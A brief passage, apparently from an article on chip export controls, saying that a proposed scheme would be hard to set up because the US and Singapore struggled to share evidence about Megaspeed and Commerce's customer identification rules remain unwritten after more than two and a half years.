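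It would be hard to set up. The US and Singaporean governments had trouble sharing evidence even about Megaspeed, which both were already investigating. Allison and Triolo expected Commerce to finish its own customer identification rules regardless of what industry and allies said, but more than two and a half years later those rules still don't exist.
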